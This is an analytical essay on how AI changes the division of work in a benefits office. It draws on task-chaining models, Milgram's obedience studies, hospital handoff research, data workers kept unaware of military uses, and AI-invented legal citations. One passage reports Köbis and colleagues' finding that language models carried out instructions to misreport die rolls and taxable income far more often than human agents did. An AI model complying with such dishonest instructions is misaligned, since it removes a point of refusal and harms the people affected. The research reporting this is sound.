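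Peyman Shahidi, who helped develop the model, told Burnham in *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, "You're saving on human time cost," but warned that a single very hard step can undermine a whole chain. An auditor would see this saving differently, because each review the firm removes was a chance for someone to compare the income with the payslip.

In the model, firms use fewer handoffs when AI makes neighbouring steps more alike. In one example, the first step needs skill 2 and four units of time, the second needs skill 4 and two units, and a handoff takes five units. Two specialists cost 26, and one person doing both steps would cost 36. If AI reduces each step to skill 2 and two units of time, one person costs 16 and two cost 18, so the firm merges the jobs and the remaining worker reviews both steps.

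The merged job can even require a more skilled worker. In another example, one worker of skill 4 replaces two of skill 3, and the cost falls from 33 to 16. Putting both steps in a single chain would cost 32, because the AI succeeds at each step only one time in eight and would rarely get both right in one attempt. The worker therefore reviews each step, which is much closer to whole-case work, where one worker or small team follows a case from start to finish.

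In a third example, the first of two steps is short, needs skill 5 and is hard for AI. The second is long, needs skill 2 and is easy for AI. Demirer and colleagues measure the AI's quality from 0 to 1. Below 0.25, two people work without AI. Between 0.25 and about 0.77, the specialist does the first step and the other worker uses AI for the second. Above 0.77, it becomes cheapest to chain both steps and employ only the worker with skill 2, who validates the final output without seeing the first step.

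At that switching point, the chain succeeds in only about 16 per cent of attempts (0.77 to the seventh power). It is still the cheapest option because each attempt costs little and the worker repeats them until one succeeds. The model therefore assumes that she notices every failure, including failures in a step that used to need someone far more skilled. If she instead accepted 5 per cent of the failed attempts and never rejected a good one, she would accept 16 good results and about 4 bad ones in every 100 attempts, so roughly a fifth of what she passed on would be wrong. If AI quality rose to 0.95, the share of wrong results would fall to about 2 per cent. Firms that switch as soon as it becomes cheaper would therefore run the greatest risk of passing on bad work.

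Demirer and colleagues tested parts of the model on 872 American occupations. They combined a government list of tasks with data on which tasks people used Anthropic's Claude for, and used a language model to put each occupation's tasks in order. Tasks done with AI appeared next to one another more often than in 1,000 random reorderings. Within similar occupations or kinds of activity, a task was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if a neighbouring task was. Occupations whose AI-suitable tasks were scattered tended to use AI for fewer of them, although a stricter definition of "suitable" gave no clear result.

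The researchers don't claim that these relationships are causal, and the data don't cover handoffs, redrawn jobs or whether validators noticed failures. The data support the idea that people use AI for runs of neighbouring tasks, but the predictions about merged jobs and low-skilled validators remain theoretical.

### Evidence from mines, offices and crowdwork

Trist and Bamforth (1951) studied what happened when British coal mines adopted the "longwall" method. Previously, a few men who had chosen one another did the whole job of cutting, loading and moving the coal from their own short stretch of the face. Under the longwall method, some forty men worked a much longer face over three shifts, with each shift responsible for one stage. The men who loaded the coal inherited any bad work from earlier shifts, whose members they rarely met. Shifts blamed one another for problems nobody could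 trace, and men stayed away from work.

This closely resembles the benefits office, where the phone agent has to deal with everyone else's mistakes. But Trist and Bamforth relied mainly on long conversations with people in the industry, although Bamforth had worked at the coalface for 18 years. The mines changed their machinery, shift pattern and group size at the same time, so we can't tell from the study how much of the trouble came from dividing the work.

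Hackman and Oldham (1976) tried to measure what makes a job motivating, using data from 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations. One of their five characteristics is task identity, the extent to which someone completes a whole and identifiable piece of work. The others are skill variety, the significance of the task, autonomy and feedback. They combine them as follows:

motivating potential = (variety + identity + significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback.

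Suppose the letter clerk's job scores 2 for variety, 2 for identity and 6 for significance on Hackman and Oldham's seven-point scales, but only 1 for autonomy and 1 for feedback. Its motivating potential is 3.3 out of 343. Letting her follow each claim from start to finish might raise identity to 6, but the total would rise only to 4.7. Raising autonomy to 4 instead would quadruple the original score. Hackman and Oldham connect task identity with finding work meaningful, and autonomy with feeling responsible for it. If they are right, an office that gives people whole cases but no discretion shouldn't expect them to feel much more responsible. Their evidence is correlational and relies heavily on what workers said about their own jobs, so it can't establish that changing a job would have these effects.

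The best experimental evidence for small tasks comes from online crowdwork. In *Break It Down* (Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, 2015), 110 people each did one of three kinds of work: adding up a receipt, sorting lines of text or transcribing about 30 seconds of speech. Each person did the work both whole and in pieces, with and without interruptions. The receipt was divided into single items, each to be added to a running total.

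People made fewer errors in all three kinds of work when it was divided into pieces, and on average 77 per cent preferred working that way. Working in pieces took longer overall, about 42 seconds longer for an uninterrupted receipt, though transcription took about the same time either way. Interruptions seemed to slow people less when they worked in pieces, but the statistical evidence was weak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the pieces helped because they moved some of the mental work onto the screen and made people follow a method.

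For the benefits office, this is a good argument for giving a reviewer a checklist. It is much less relevant to dividing a claim between four people, because each participant did every piece without handing anything over. The tasks also had obvious parts and a single correct answer, and Cheng and colleagues caution that many complex tasks lack that structure.

*Supporting Collaborative Writing with Microtasks* (Teevan, Iqbal and von Veh, 2016) describes a system that divides report writing between people. It separates generating ideas, labelling them and writing paragraphs from a few related ideas, so that each person can contribute with limited awareness of what the others are doing. The writers still wanted ownership of what they contributed, and they still had to coordinate on anything that required discussion.

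Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine (2017) studied work in which the plan has to change, following 22 crowd workers in six teams that built websites using predefined workflows. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often stopped them from adapting when the work turned out differently than expected. These were case studies without a comparison group, so they don't show that whole-task teams would have done better. The misread payslip presented the same difficulty, because the right next step wasn't in the workflow.

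### What four handoffs cost

Before a refusal letter leaves the benefits office, the claim passes from the claimant to the payslip reader, then to the model, the reviewer and the letter clerk. Suppose each of these four handoffs loses a relevant fact in 2 per cent of claims, independently of the others. About 92.2 per cent of claims (0.98⁴) would then get through all four intact. The other 7.8 per cent would lose at least one fact, which is about 155 of the week's 2,000 refusals.

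The losses may not be independent, since the same unusual claims probably cause trouble at every step. If the losses always fell on the same claims, only 2 per cent of claims would be affected, compared with 8 per cent if they never did. The office can find out how much the losses overlap by marking where each relevant fact disappeared in the finished cases from the mapping exercise.

Now suppose one officer handles each refusal from upload to letter. Only the handoff from the claimant remains, so about 40 refusals lose a fact instead of 155. If this takes 12 more minutes per refusal, it adds 400 hours a week to the 240 that reviewers already work, which would require about 13 more full-time reviewers. The office would spend about 3.5 hours for each of the 115 claims it protected. If only one lost fact in four would have changed the decision, it would spend about 14 hours for each decision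 it corrected.

That may be worthwhile when a mistake could make someone lose their home, but the office can probably get most of the benefit in less time. Suppose 400 of the refusals involve irregular income and account for half of the avoidable losses. Whole-case work on these alone would take 80 extra hours and protect about 58 claims, at around 1.4 hours each. These cases are hard to recognise, because the payslip reader did not detect that it had misread the back payment. The office could ask claimants whether any payment covered more than one month, and route claims by their answers.

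### Fragments, whole cases or a case owner

It makes sense to split off a step when a worker can get it right using only what is on the screen and someone else can check it separately. The case for splitting is stronger when the step takes expertise, when people should see as little personal data as possible, or when an error is easy to reverse. Checking an address meets most of these conditions, but deciding whether someone's income is too high doesn't, because the answer depends on facts from several parts of the file.

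Whole-case work is better when those facts have to be read together, when the person affected can't tell which step went wrong, and when a mistake does serious harm before anyone corrects it. It requires more training. It also gives one officer more access and discretion, so a second person should still approve changes to bank details, and someone should compare decisions between officers. The officer also needs the authority to depart from the recommendation, because otherwise she could follow the whole claim but not change its outcome.

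A named case owner suits work that has to stay divided, for example because it needs several specialists. The owner can see the whole file, ask the people involved for their reasons, hold back the decision and explain it to the claimant, without doing every step herself. This helps only if the relevant facts are still in the file and the owner has time to look for them. An owner who can't hold back a decision is named on the letter but is otherwise in the same position as the phone agent.

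The benefits office could use all three. It could leave address checks as a fragment, give irregular incomes to whole-case officers, and make each reviewer the owner of any other refusal she confirms. Each reviewer confirms up to 250 refusals a week. If one claimant in ten rang and each call took ten minutes, she would need just over four more hours a week. Across eight reviewers, that is about one extra full-time post.

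## Telling workers what their part is for and what becomes of it

However the benefits office divides its claims, most of what a worker knows about a claim comes from a colleague or a program. A case owner can look for a missing fact only if she has some reason to think it is missing. The office therefore has to decide what information should travel with the work. Four kinds matter, and they support different decisions:

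- Purpose: what the whole process is for. A worker needs this to decide whether to take part at all, and what to do with a case that her instructions don't cover.
- Origin: where the input came from, including whether an AI system made it and whether anyone has checked it. This affects what she should check and how thoroughly.
- Next steps: who will act on her work, and when. She needs this to decide what to pass on and whether to hold a case back. A slip that a colleague will catch tomorrow deserves less of her time than one that costs someone this month's rent.
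- Effect: whether anything she did made a difference. Without this she can't correct her own judgement, or tell whether a warning needs repeating.

Not everyone needs all four in detail. The letter clerk can check a postcode without knowing how the supplier trained the model, but a reviewer can't sensibly confirm a refusal without knowing where the income figure came from.

### Work with an undisclosed purpose

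The clearest cases of workers not knowing what their tasks are for come from data work, in which people transcribe recordings or label images that companies use to train AI systems. *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), a Bureau of Investigative Journalism report carried by the Pulitzer Center, examines Appen, an Australian company that recruits gig workers around the world.

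The reporters saw contracts worth $17 million that US military agencies awarded Appen for language projects between 2005 and 2020. Of this, $145,000 was for work connected with the Rivet Joint, a surveillance plane that intercepts communications. Two contracts mentioned Somali, and one of them covered a database of telephone conversations for building speech recognition. Nine former managers said Appen closely guarded the details of its military projects, even inside the company.

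The reporters could only infer what any particular worker contributed. Ismail, whose name they changed, left Somalia as a child and transcribed Somali audio for Appen while living in a Kenyan refugee camp. He and his friends used to ask one another what the recordings were for. A clip might last two minutes and have no connection with the next, and the platform hid even the project manager's name. The reporters don't know whether his transcripts went to the US military, and they found no evidence that the Somali contracts had anything to do with the plane. Appen did not respond to their questions, and the British defence ministry, which owns three of the planes, declined to comment on the contracts.

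The evidence is firmer for an earlier case, Project Maven. This US Defense Department programme used Google's AI to help analysts sort drone video. In 2019 The Intercept reported that Google had sent satellite images to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, whose gig workers labelled the objects in them. Emails showed the connection, and Will Pleskow, a Figure Eight account executive, confirmed it. He said the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military, and that most customers chose to stay anonymous. When The Intercept asked whether gig workers were still contributing, Google referred the question to Figure Eight, which did not respond.

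Google's own employees did find out about the project. Several resigned, others protested, and Google announced that it would not renew the work after the first phase. Pleskow knew of no similar discontent among the labellers. Part of the difference is that contractors on a platform that may pay a dollar an hour have far less bargaining power than Google engineers, but workers also can't refuse work because of its purpose if they don't know what that purpose is.

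Gig workers often get a reason for the task. One former Figure Eight worker gave the example "Draw boxes around a certain product to help machines recognize it." That explains the instruction but not the project's larger aim. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) describes the same gap on a marketplace where AI agents can hire people. Applicants see the task description but not the objective behind it, and can't reliably tell whether a person or an AI agent is hiring them. Mehta and Deshkumar studied the site's design and 303 listings but did not interview workers.

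Workers who don't know what their work is for may try to guess from the task. Kauffman (2026), in *Done Data Work?*, describes labelling satellite and aerial images for the company GeoHIVE. At first she marked nesting cranes, whales and Galápagos tortoises. Several years later the instructions changed to marking border crossings in a desert, with footpaths and lone tyre tracks as examples. She did a few, suspected that someone would use the data to catch people, and stopped. She then found that GeoHIVE's owner had contracts with the US homeland security and defence departments. She still doesn't know what those images were for, and accepts that the project may have been a good one.

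Workers who ask a manager may still not learn what their work is for. *‘I hope this isn’t for weapons’* (Miceli, 2024) describes Fatma, a young Syrian refugee who was labelling satellite images for a company in Bulgaria and thought the buildings and vehicles looked familiar. Her manager said that the company refused work on warfare and that the client made autonomous piloting systems for air transport. The client's website confirmed this but also listed drones, with surveillance among their uses. The manager may have been honest and still left out what Fatma most wanted to know. A statement of purpose should therefore cover the immediate use, the kind of customer and any other uses the client advertises.

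Staff at the benefits office could misunderstand what their work is for even though the office has no secret client. If the manager introduced the review to protect valid claims but the reviewers think they are there to catch fraud, they may do the opposite of what she intended when they see a doubtful payslip.

### What a stated purpose does to the work

Telling people the purpose might also make them work better. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested this with 2,471 workers in the United States and India, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. Everyone was asked to click on the centre of each cell in a medical image. One group were told they were marking tumour cells to help researchers, and were thanked for it. A control group marked "objects of interest" without any explanation. A third group got no explanation either,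 and were told that their work would be discarded. Pay fell from 10 cents for the first image to 2 cents for later ones, and people could stop when they liked.

Of the workers who knew the purpose, 80.6 per cent labelled at least one image and 45.6 per cent labelled five or more, compared with 76.2 and 37.1 per cent of the control group. Knowing the purpose raised the share of cells that workers marked precisely by only 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Knowing that the work would be discarded lowered that share by 7.2 points, although these workers did about as much work as the control group. Chandler and Kapelner conclude that more meaning increases both the quantity and the quality of work, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

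The experiment can't separate the effects of purpose and gratitude, because the same group received both. The loss of accuracy is also hard to interpret. People who knew their work would be discarded had no reason to expect anyone to check it, and those who finished did not rate the task as significantly less meaningful than the control group did. Chandler and Kapelner expect their results to apply to other short-term jobs, but not readily to long-term employment.

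Explaining the purpose of the work to staff in the benefits office takes little effort and may make them more willing to do it, but it probably won't help them catch many more misread payslips. The greater danger seems to be that staff will think nobody uses their work. A reviewer who has to write a paragraph whenever she overrides the model has little reason to write it carefully if she suspects that nobody reads it.

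### Where the input came from

Two law firms representing the plaintiff got into trouble over undisclosed AI research in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), a federal insurance case in California. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, was handling a dispute over documents as the court's special master. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to lawyers at K&L Gates, who worked it into the text. They did not know that AI had produced the research, and did not ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, at least two of the authorities did not exist, and several quotations were fake.

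Wilner could not confirm two of the citations and emailed the lawyers. Later that day K&L Gates sent a revised brief that left out those two but still contained about half a dozen AI errors. He learned that AI had been used only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves. By his own account, the cited authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him, and he had come close to putting fake ones into a judicial order.

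In his order, Wilner criticised both firms. He said that sending the outline without disclosing its origin had put the other lawyers "in harm's way", but that they should have checked it anyway. He thought the resubmission was perhaps the worst failure. He struck the briefs and ordered the firms to pay $31,100, but penalised no individual lawyer, calling the affair "a collective debacle". The plaintiff was not at fault and did not have to pay, but Wilner refused her requests over the disputed documents.

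A label on the outline would have made the two bad citations more informative, though the duty to check the outline would have remained. A tool that invents one case has quite possibly invented others, so the sensible response is to check all 27 citations, whereas a lawyer who mistypes a case name may have made only that mistake. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that a program misread one back payment has a reason to look at other claims with back payments.

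A label must describe a particular fact to be useful. All 10,000 weekly claims pass through the payslip reader, so a banner reading "AI-assisted" would appear on every one and help nobody choose what to check. The reviewer needs to know that a program took this income from this payslip, and that nobody has compared the two. A label reading "Checked" would be just as vague, because the correction clerk looks only at the fields the program marked as doubtful. The label should also stay attached to the fact, since a warning in a covering email is lost when the next person pastes the text into another document. Whether explaining why the model recommended a refusal improves checking is a separate question.

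### Lessons from hospital handoffs

When doctors hand over patients at the end of a shift, they have to decide what their colleagues need to know. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested a method called I-PASS with trainee doctors at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the doctor taking over repeats the main points so that the other can correct any misunderstanding.

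The researchers examined 10,740 admissions from the six months before and the six months after each hospital introduced the method. Per 100 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8, and cases of harm that doctors could have prevented fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handoffs lengthened only from 2.4 to 2.5 minutes per patient.

The study had no control group, so other improvements over the same period might explain the results. Starmer and colleagues think the programme is the likeliest explanation, partly because the rate of unpreventable harm did not change significantly. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, even though handoffs improved at all of them. The doctors also attended a workshop, practised in role-play and received feedback from senior staff who watched them, so an office that copied only the form might benefit much less.

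Better handoff notes don't always lead to measurably better results. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 electronic handoffs. Eighteen months after I-PASS training, eight of nine elements of the notes were still better than before, but the rates of readmission, urinary infection and blood clots had not changed significantly. According to *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, it is also not yet known how well the method lasts among more experienced doctors.

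On a hospital ward, two doctors at a shift change have similar training, and the one leaving can answer questions. In the benefits office, the reviewer takes over from a payslip reader and a model, neither of which can notice that she has misunderstood. The note written for her therefore has to include what a colleague would mention only if asked, above all what nobody has checked.

### Finding out whether it mattered

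Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months while an AI learning assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each week the tutors had to read at least five anonymised conversations and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. They found the work repetitive, and most couldn't tell whether their feedback achieved anything. Seven of the eight brought up this uncertainty in a workshop after six weeks. One tutor said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

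The researchers then changed the interface so that tutors could filter the conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. They also condensed the tutors' feedback into new instructions for the assistant, mainly to shorten its explanations of context and give away less in its hints. Tutors liked choosing their conversations, and sharing them created what one called "a sense of community". Ratings of mastery, which covers understanding the task and getting feedback on it, rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. But in the second workshop, after twelve weeks, all eight were still unsure what their interventions achieved.

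The tutors had good reason to doubt it, because their feedback changed the assistant only once. The lecturer reasonably wanted to establish how good the feedback was before exposing students to its effects, but this left the tutors with very little effect to see. Faas and colleagues argue that interface design can't make up for the lack of a connection between an intervention and both the system's behaviour and the people it affects.

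The tutors also lacked a common standard. One tutor saw a problem in one conversation and the opposite problem in another. Tutors gave inconsistent feedback, noticed this and asked for guidance. An interface can show people where they disagree, but somebody still has to decide how the assistant should behave. The study had only eight tutors, no comparison group and about three weeks of using the new interface, so it can't show how large or lasting these effects are, but it does describe in detail how people come to doubt the value of a checking job.

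The benefits office would face a similar problem if it relied on appeals for feedback. Suppose its eight reviewers miss 60 of the week's 100 wrong recommendations, and one in ten of those claimants appeals. The office would learn of only six mistakes, fewer than one per reviewer, and perhaps only months later. A reviewer who had missed seven or eight that week might hear of none and conclude that she was doing well. She should also learn about errors found through phone calls, and about what the office did to fix the cause. If the supplier has not fixed it yet, telling her so is still useful, because it gives her a reason to keep opening payslips.

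### A handoff note for the benefits office

The following note could go with the misread payslip when it reaches the reviewer. It keeps the main parts of I-PASS and adds the source of the facts and the eventual outcome. The details are invented, and nobody has tested this version.

| Part of the note | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is at stake | £600 a month in housing support; the claimant reports two months of rent arrears |
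| Question to decide | Is the household's regular income below £1,800 a month? |
| Where the facts came from | Income of £2,400: a program read it from the May payslip, and nobody has compared the two. Rent: a correction clerk checked it against the lease. Refusal: recommended by the model |
| What to do | Open the payslip from this screen and find out what period the payment covers |
| If something doesn't fit | Hold the refusal and send the claim to an irregular-income officer |
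| What happens next | If you confirm, the letter goes out at 5 p.m. Nobody will check the income again unless the claimant complains or appeals |
| Reviewer's reply | "The £2,400 is back pay for three months. Refusal held and claim passed on." |
| What came of it | The officer approved the claim on 9 June. This was the eleventh such error this month, and the manager has reported it to the supplier |

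Software can fill in every entry before the reviewer's reply. The reply replaces the spoken synthesis in I-PASS, and it should require a fact found only on the payslip, here the period of the payment. A box marked "I have checked the income" would take less time, but the reviewer could tick it without opening the payslip. She receives the last entry after the case has closed, and the office has to supply it from the officer's decision and its own record of errors.

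If a refusal does go out, the phone agent needs a shorter version. It could give the reason, the payslip behind it, the name of the reviewer who confirmed it and the deadline for appeal. When the claimant calls to ask why he was turned down, the agent could then tell him which income figure the office used, and he could say straight away that it was back pay.

### Confidentiality and overload

Some information shouldn't be passed along with the work. The letter clerk can know that an income figure came from a payslip without seeing the payslip, and a reviewer can learn that a colleague approved a claim without reading the medical letter the approval was based on. The office may also want to keep the details of its fraud checks from phone agents, who could repeat them to callers. It should then give agents the name of someone who can see the details and look into a complaint. Feedback also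 creates a privacy problem. Faas and colleagues point out that bringing tutors closer to students would make individual students more visible to the tutors.

Commercial and military secrecy is harder to deal with. Miceli reports that AI companies often defend it as a way to protect their competitive edge. That may justify hiding a client's name or a product's design, but it is a weaker reason for hiding whether the work is for surveillance. Kauffman accepts that some work is classified and proposes letting data workers opt out of projects on weapons or surveillance. Platforms already exclude people from tasks because they don't own an iPhone, so she sees no reason they couldn't exclude those who object. This would let workers refuse without learning who the client is. But it would depend on clients describing their projects honestly, and a firm like Fatma's client might see no need to mention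 surveillance when ordering images for a piloting system. Workers who badly need the money may also feel unable to opt out.

Too much information can be as unhelpful as too little. A reviewer has 7.2 minutes for each case. A note that takes her a minute to read would use about a seventh of that time, or 33 hours a week across the office. Having staff type the notes at three minutes each would take another 100 hours. The note should therefore include the source of a fact only if that fact could change the decision. Feedback can come as a weekly summary, with a separate message only when someone has reversed one of her decisions.

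Warnings also become less effective when they appear on every case. The office might save the full note for claims in which the latest payslip differs sharply from the one before, and use two lines for the rest. If 300 of the 2,000 refusals met that test, reading the full notes would take five hours a week instead of 33. This rule will miss some claims, such as those with only one payslip on file. The office could attach the full note to 50 of the other claims at random, which would add less than an hour of reading, and count the errors found in them.

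## How divided work changes the sense of responsibility

Even a reviewer with a good handoff note may not act on it. She may open the payslip, suspect that £2,400 is a lot for one month, and confirm the refusal anyway because the model recommended it and the claimant can appeal. People often seem to feel less responsible for work they share, and researchers have proposed several explanations, each of which suggests a different remedy.

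### Distance, numbers, orders and choice

Distance is the simplest explanation. The letter clerk never speaks to the people she writes to, so the harm of a wrong refusal is less vivid to her than to the phone agent. If distance weakens her sense of responsibility, a few afternoons answering the phones should make her more careful, even if her own part of the work stays the same.

Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels responsible for a gradually smaller share of an outcome as more people contribute to it. One of six workers should therefore feel less responsible than one of two, however close either is to the claimant. If this is right, telling the reviewer that nobody will check the claimant's income after her should make her feel somewhat more responsible.

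Obedience depends on who gives the instructions. The psychologist Stanley Milgram argued that people who accept someone's authority can enter an "agentic state". Blass (1999) explains in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* that people in this state feel responsible to the authority but not for what they do on its orders. Their sense of responsibility should therefore return when the authority leaves the room or when two authorities disagree.

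Lack of choice can reduce a person's sense of responsibility even when they have no orders and no colleagues. If lack of choice is the cause, a reviewer should feel about as responsible with two workable options as with six, but much less responsible with only one.

A real office usually combines all four. Unfortunately, so do many of the experiments.

### When someone else presses the switch

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) asked people to give increasingly severe electric shocks to a "learner" in what they thought was a study of learning. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. The shock generator had 30 switches, labelled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". Of the 40 participants, 26 obeyed the experimenter up to the last switch.

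Milgram then ran many variations. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of them, with 740 participants, of whom 43.6 per cent went to the maximum of 450 volts. These are the variations that bear most on divided work:

| Variation | Went to 450 volts | Explanation it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in another room but audible (the standard version) | 25 of 40 | Comparison for the others |
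| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | Distance |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | Distance |
| Participant reads out the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 | Distance and diffusion |
| Two fellow "teachers" refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | Diffusion |
| Experimenter leaves and can be reached by phone | 9 of 40 | Obedience |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 | Obedience |
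| Participant chooses the shock level without orders | 1 of 40 | Obedience and choice |

Like the letter clerk, the participants who only read out the questions did a job that was necessary but looked harmless. Almost all of them continued to the end. It's hard to say why, because the variation changed several things at once. These participants were further from the harmful act, they shared the work, and they watched somebody else obey. They may also have thought that refusing would make no difference.

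The other variations help a little. Distance from the learner clearly mattered, although hearing him protest through a wall made almost no difference: 26 of 40 participants continued when he didn't cry out and 25 when he did. What other people did evidently mattered more than how many there were. In groups of three, only four participants continued when their two colleagues refused to go on, but 29 did when the colleagues urged them to obey. Haslam and colleagues tested 14 features of the experiments and found that eight, most of all explicit orders, independently predicted whether people continued.

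Kilham and Mann (1974) studied two roles that organisations often give to different people. Some participants passed on the experimenter's orders to give shocks, and others carried them out. Those who passed on the orders were more likely to continue to the end. Physical distance could explain this, since they didn't touch the switch, but they could also tell themselves that the order came from above and that somebody else would decide whether to follow it.

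People may obey because someone is in charge or because that person seems to know best. Blass showed college students part of a film of an obedient participant and asked them to rank six explanations for his behaviour. They ranked the experimenter's expertise first and his right to give orders a very close second. When one of Milgram's participants, an electrical engineer, stopped at 255 volts, the experimenter tried to get him to continue by assuring him that there was no permanent damage. The engineer replied that he had experienced shocks himself and knew what they were like. A reviewer might follow the model because she thinks it is more likely to be right, or because her manager expects her to. Showing her the model's mistakes could correct excessive trust in it, but it won't help much if she is obeying her manager.

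Milgram's percentages shouldn't be applied to an office. Most variations had 40 participants and some only 20. Recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his four scripted prompts, and many participants seem to have doubted that the set-up was real. Haslam and colleagues describe the results of later replications as mixed. Some recent work still finds obedience, to male and female authority figures alike, according to PsyPost's *People will follow harmful orders regardless of an authority figure's gender*. The effects of orders and of distance from the victim are fairly reliable because they appear across several of Milgram's variations. The figure of 37 out of 40 comes from a single variation, though Kilham and Mann's result is consistent with it. The experiments recorded what people did, and it is Milgram's interpretation that they did it because they felt less responsible.

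### Passing the decision on

People can also divide work deliberately so that somebody else takes the blame. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested this in *Shifting the Blame* with groups of four students who shared 20 points worth real money. A "dictator" could give everyone 5 points, keep 9 and give 9 to a deputy and 1 to each of the two others, or let the deputy choose between these splits. One of the two others could then pay 1 point to take away up to 7 points from the rest of the group.

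When the dictator made the unfair choice himself, he lost 4.27 points on average. When he delegated and the deputy made the same choice, he lost 1.31 and the deputy lost 3.96. Dictators seem to have expected this, since only 17 per cent delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56 per cent when somebody could. When groups played for ten rounds, the dictators delegated more often over time, and the others did not learn to punish them more for it.

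Delegating to a device reduced punishment less. In another version of the experiment, the dictator could let a die decide, with a 40 per cent chance of the unfair split. If the die produced that split, he lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 if he chose it himself. He was punished less even though nobody could seriously think the die was to blame.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring responsibility by how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. Their measure predicted these punishments better than measures based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions. Suppose that a valid claim with a misread payslip has a 60 per cent chance of being refused when it reaches the reviewer, 98 per cent after she confirms, and 100 per cent after the clerk sends the letter. Of the 40-point increase, the reviewer accounts for 38 points, or 95 per cent, and the clerk for 2 points,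 or 5 per cent, whereas simple diffusion would give them half each.

The experiment measured how much blame other people assigned, not how responsible the dictators felt. But in an office, the incentive is a problem regardless of how anyone feels. A manager who is held responsible for the backlog, while her reviewers are held responsible for mistakes, has a good reason to leave difficult refusals to them.

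### Delegating to AI

Handing work to an AI system can let someone ask for a bad result without spelling it out. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to roll a die and report the number, and paid them 1 cent for a one, 2 cents for a two and so on. Nobody could check the rolls. About 95 per cent of those who reported the numbers themselves were honest.

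Others had to let a program report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. When they had to write a rule for each number, such as what to report after a two, about 75 per cent asked for honest reports. When they chose a set of examples for the program to learn from, about half did. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent did. The results were almost the same in a second study, where people could choose whether to delegate.

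The dial is uncomfortably similar to how organisations set targets. A manager at the benefits office might well ask the supplier to tune the model so that the backlog falls by a fifth, without saying how, even though she would probably never write a rule saying "refuse people who have received back pay".

Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language for a human or a language model. They found no evidence that people asked the model to cheat more than the human in the die task, and the difference was small in a similar task about declaring income for tax. So the vagueness of the instruction seems to matter more than whether a machine receives it. But human agents followed only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The four language models followed about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die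 task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each instruction reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty did.

Newer models have since replaced all four, so the exact rates are already out of date. Whatever the current rates are, a chain of human workers contains several people who might refuse. An office that automates the letter clerk's step saves her wages but has one fewer person who might refuse.

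People may also be more willing to hand moral decisions to a machine than to another person. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, offered people a choice between donating $5 for a mosquito net for one child and $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers made the donation for one participant in ten. Participants could also delegate the choice. In the first study, 17 per cent did so when the alternative was an AI, and 6.75 per cent when it was another participant. In a larger study in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 per cent.

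People who delegated felt about 0.76 points less responsible on a five-point scale than those who didn't, and the gap was 0.24 points wider if they had delegated to the AI. But they had chosen to delegate, so they may have felt less responsible to begin with. Hüholt and Szech think that people delegate partly to escape responsibility, and that they talk themselves into trusting the AI so they can hand over the decision. In support of this, participants with an AI available rated AI's moral abilities slightly higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (2.81 compared with 2.63 out of 5).

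The participants' own explanations fit this less well. In the first study, 44 per cent of those who chose the AI said it would make a better decision, and only 19 per cent said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who chose a person, 44 per cent gave responsibility as a reason. People may not know or admit their real motives. The participants also had little reason to expect a better decision from the AI, since they knew nothing about how it worked. It was a model trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves.

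### Six actions or one

The drone study by Faas and colleagues comes closest to testing lack of choice on its own. Each of the 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone in trouble, for example because of strong wind or a failing battery. They then had seven seconds to choose among six actions, such as flying higher or landing at once. A simulated AI greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving some people with all six options and others with four, two or one. In the last video the drone crashed whatever they did, and afterwards they rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

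People with one available action felt much less responsible than people with two, four or six. Ratings in those three groups did not differ significantly, though with about 70 people in each group, the study could have missed small differences. We would expect this sudden drop if people feel less responsible when they have no choice. People with one action don't seem to have shifted responsibility to the developer, whom all four groups held about equally responsible.

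The group with one action also made the most accurate decisions, and made them fastest. The accuracy was built into the experiment, because in the first nine videos the AI never greyed out the correct action. The single remaining action was therefore always right, and participants could go wrong only by rejecting it or running out of time. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Give Me a Choice* (2024), reports that people with one action found the task less demanding than those with four or six did. They also felt less autonomous, but were about as motivated.

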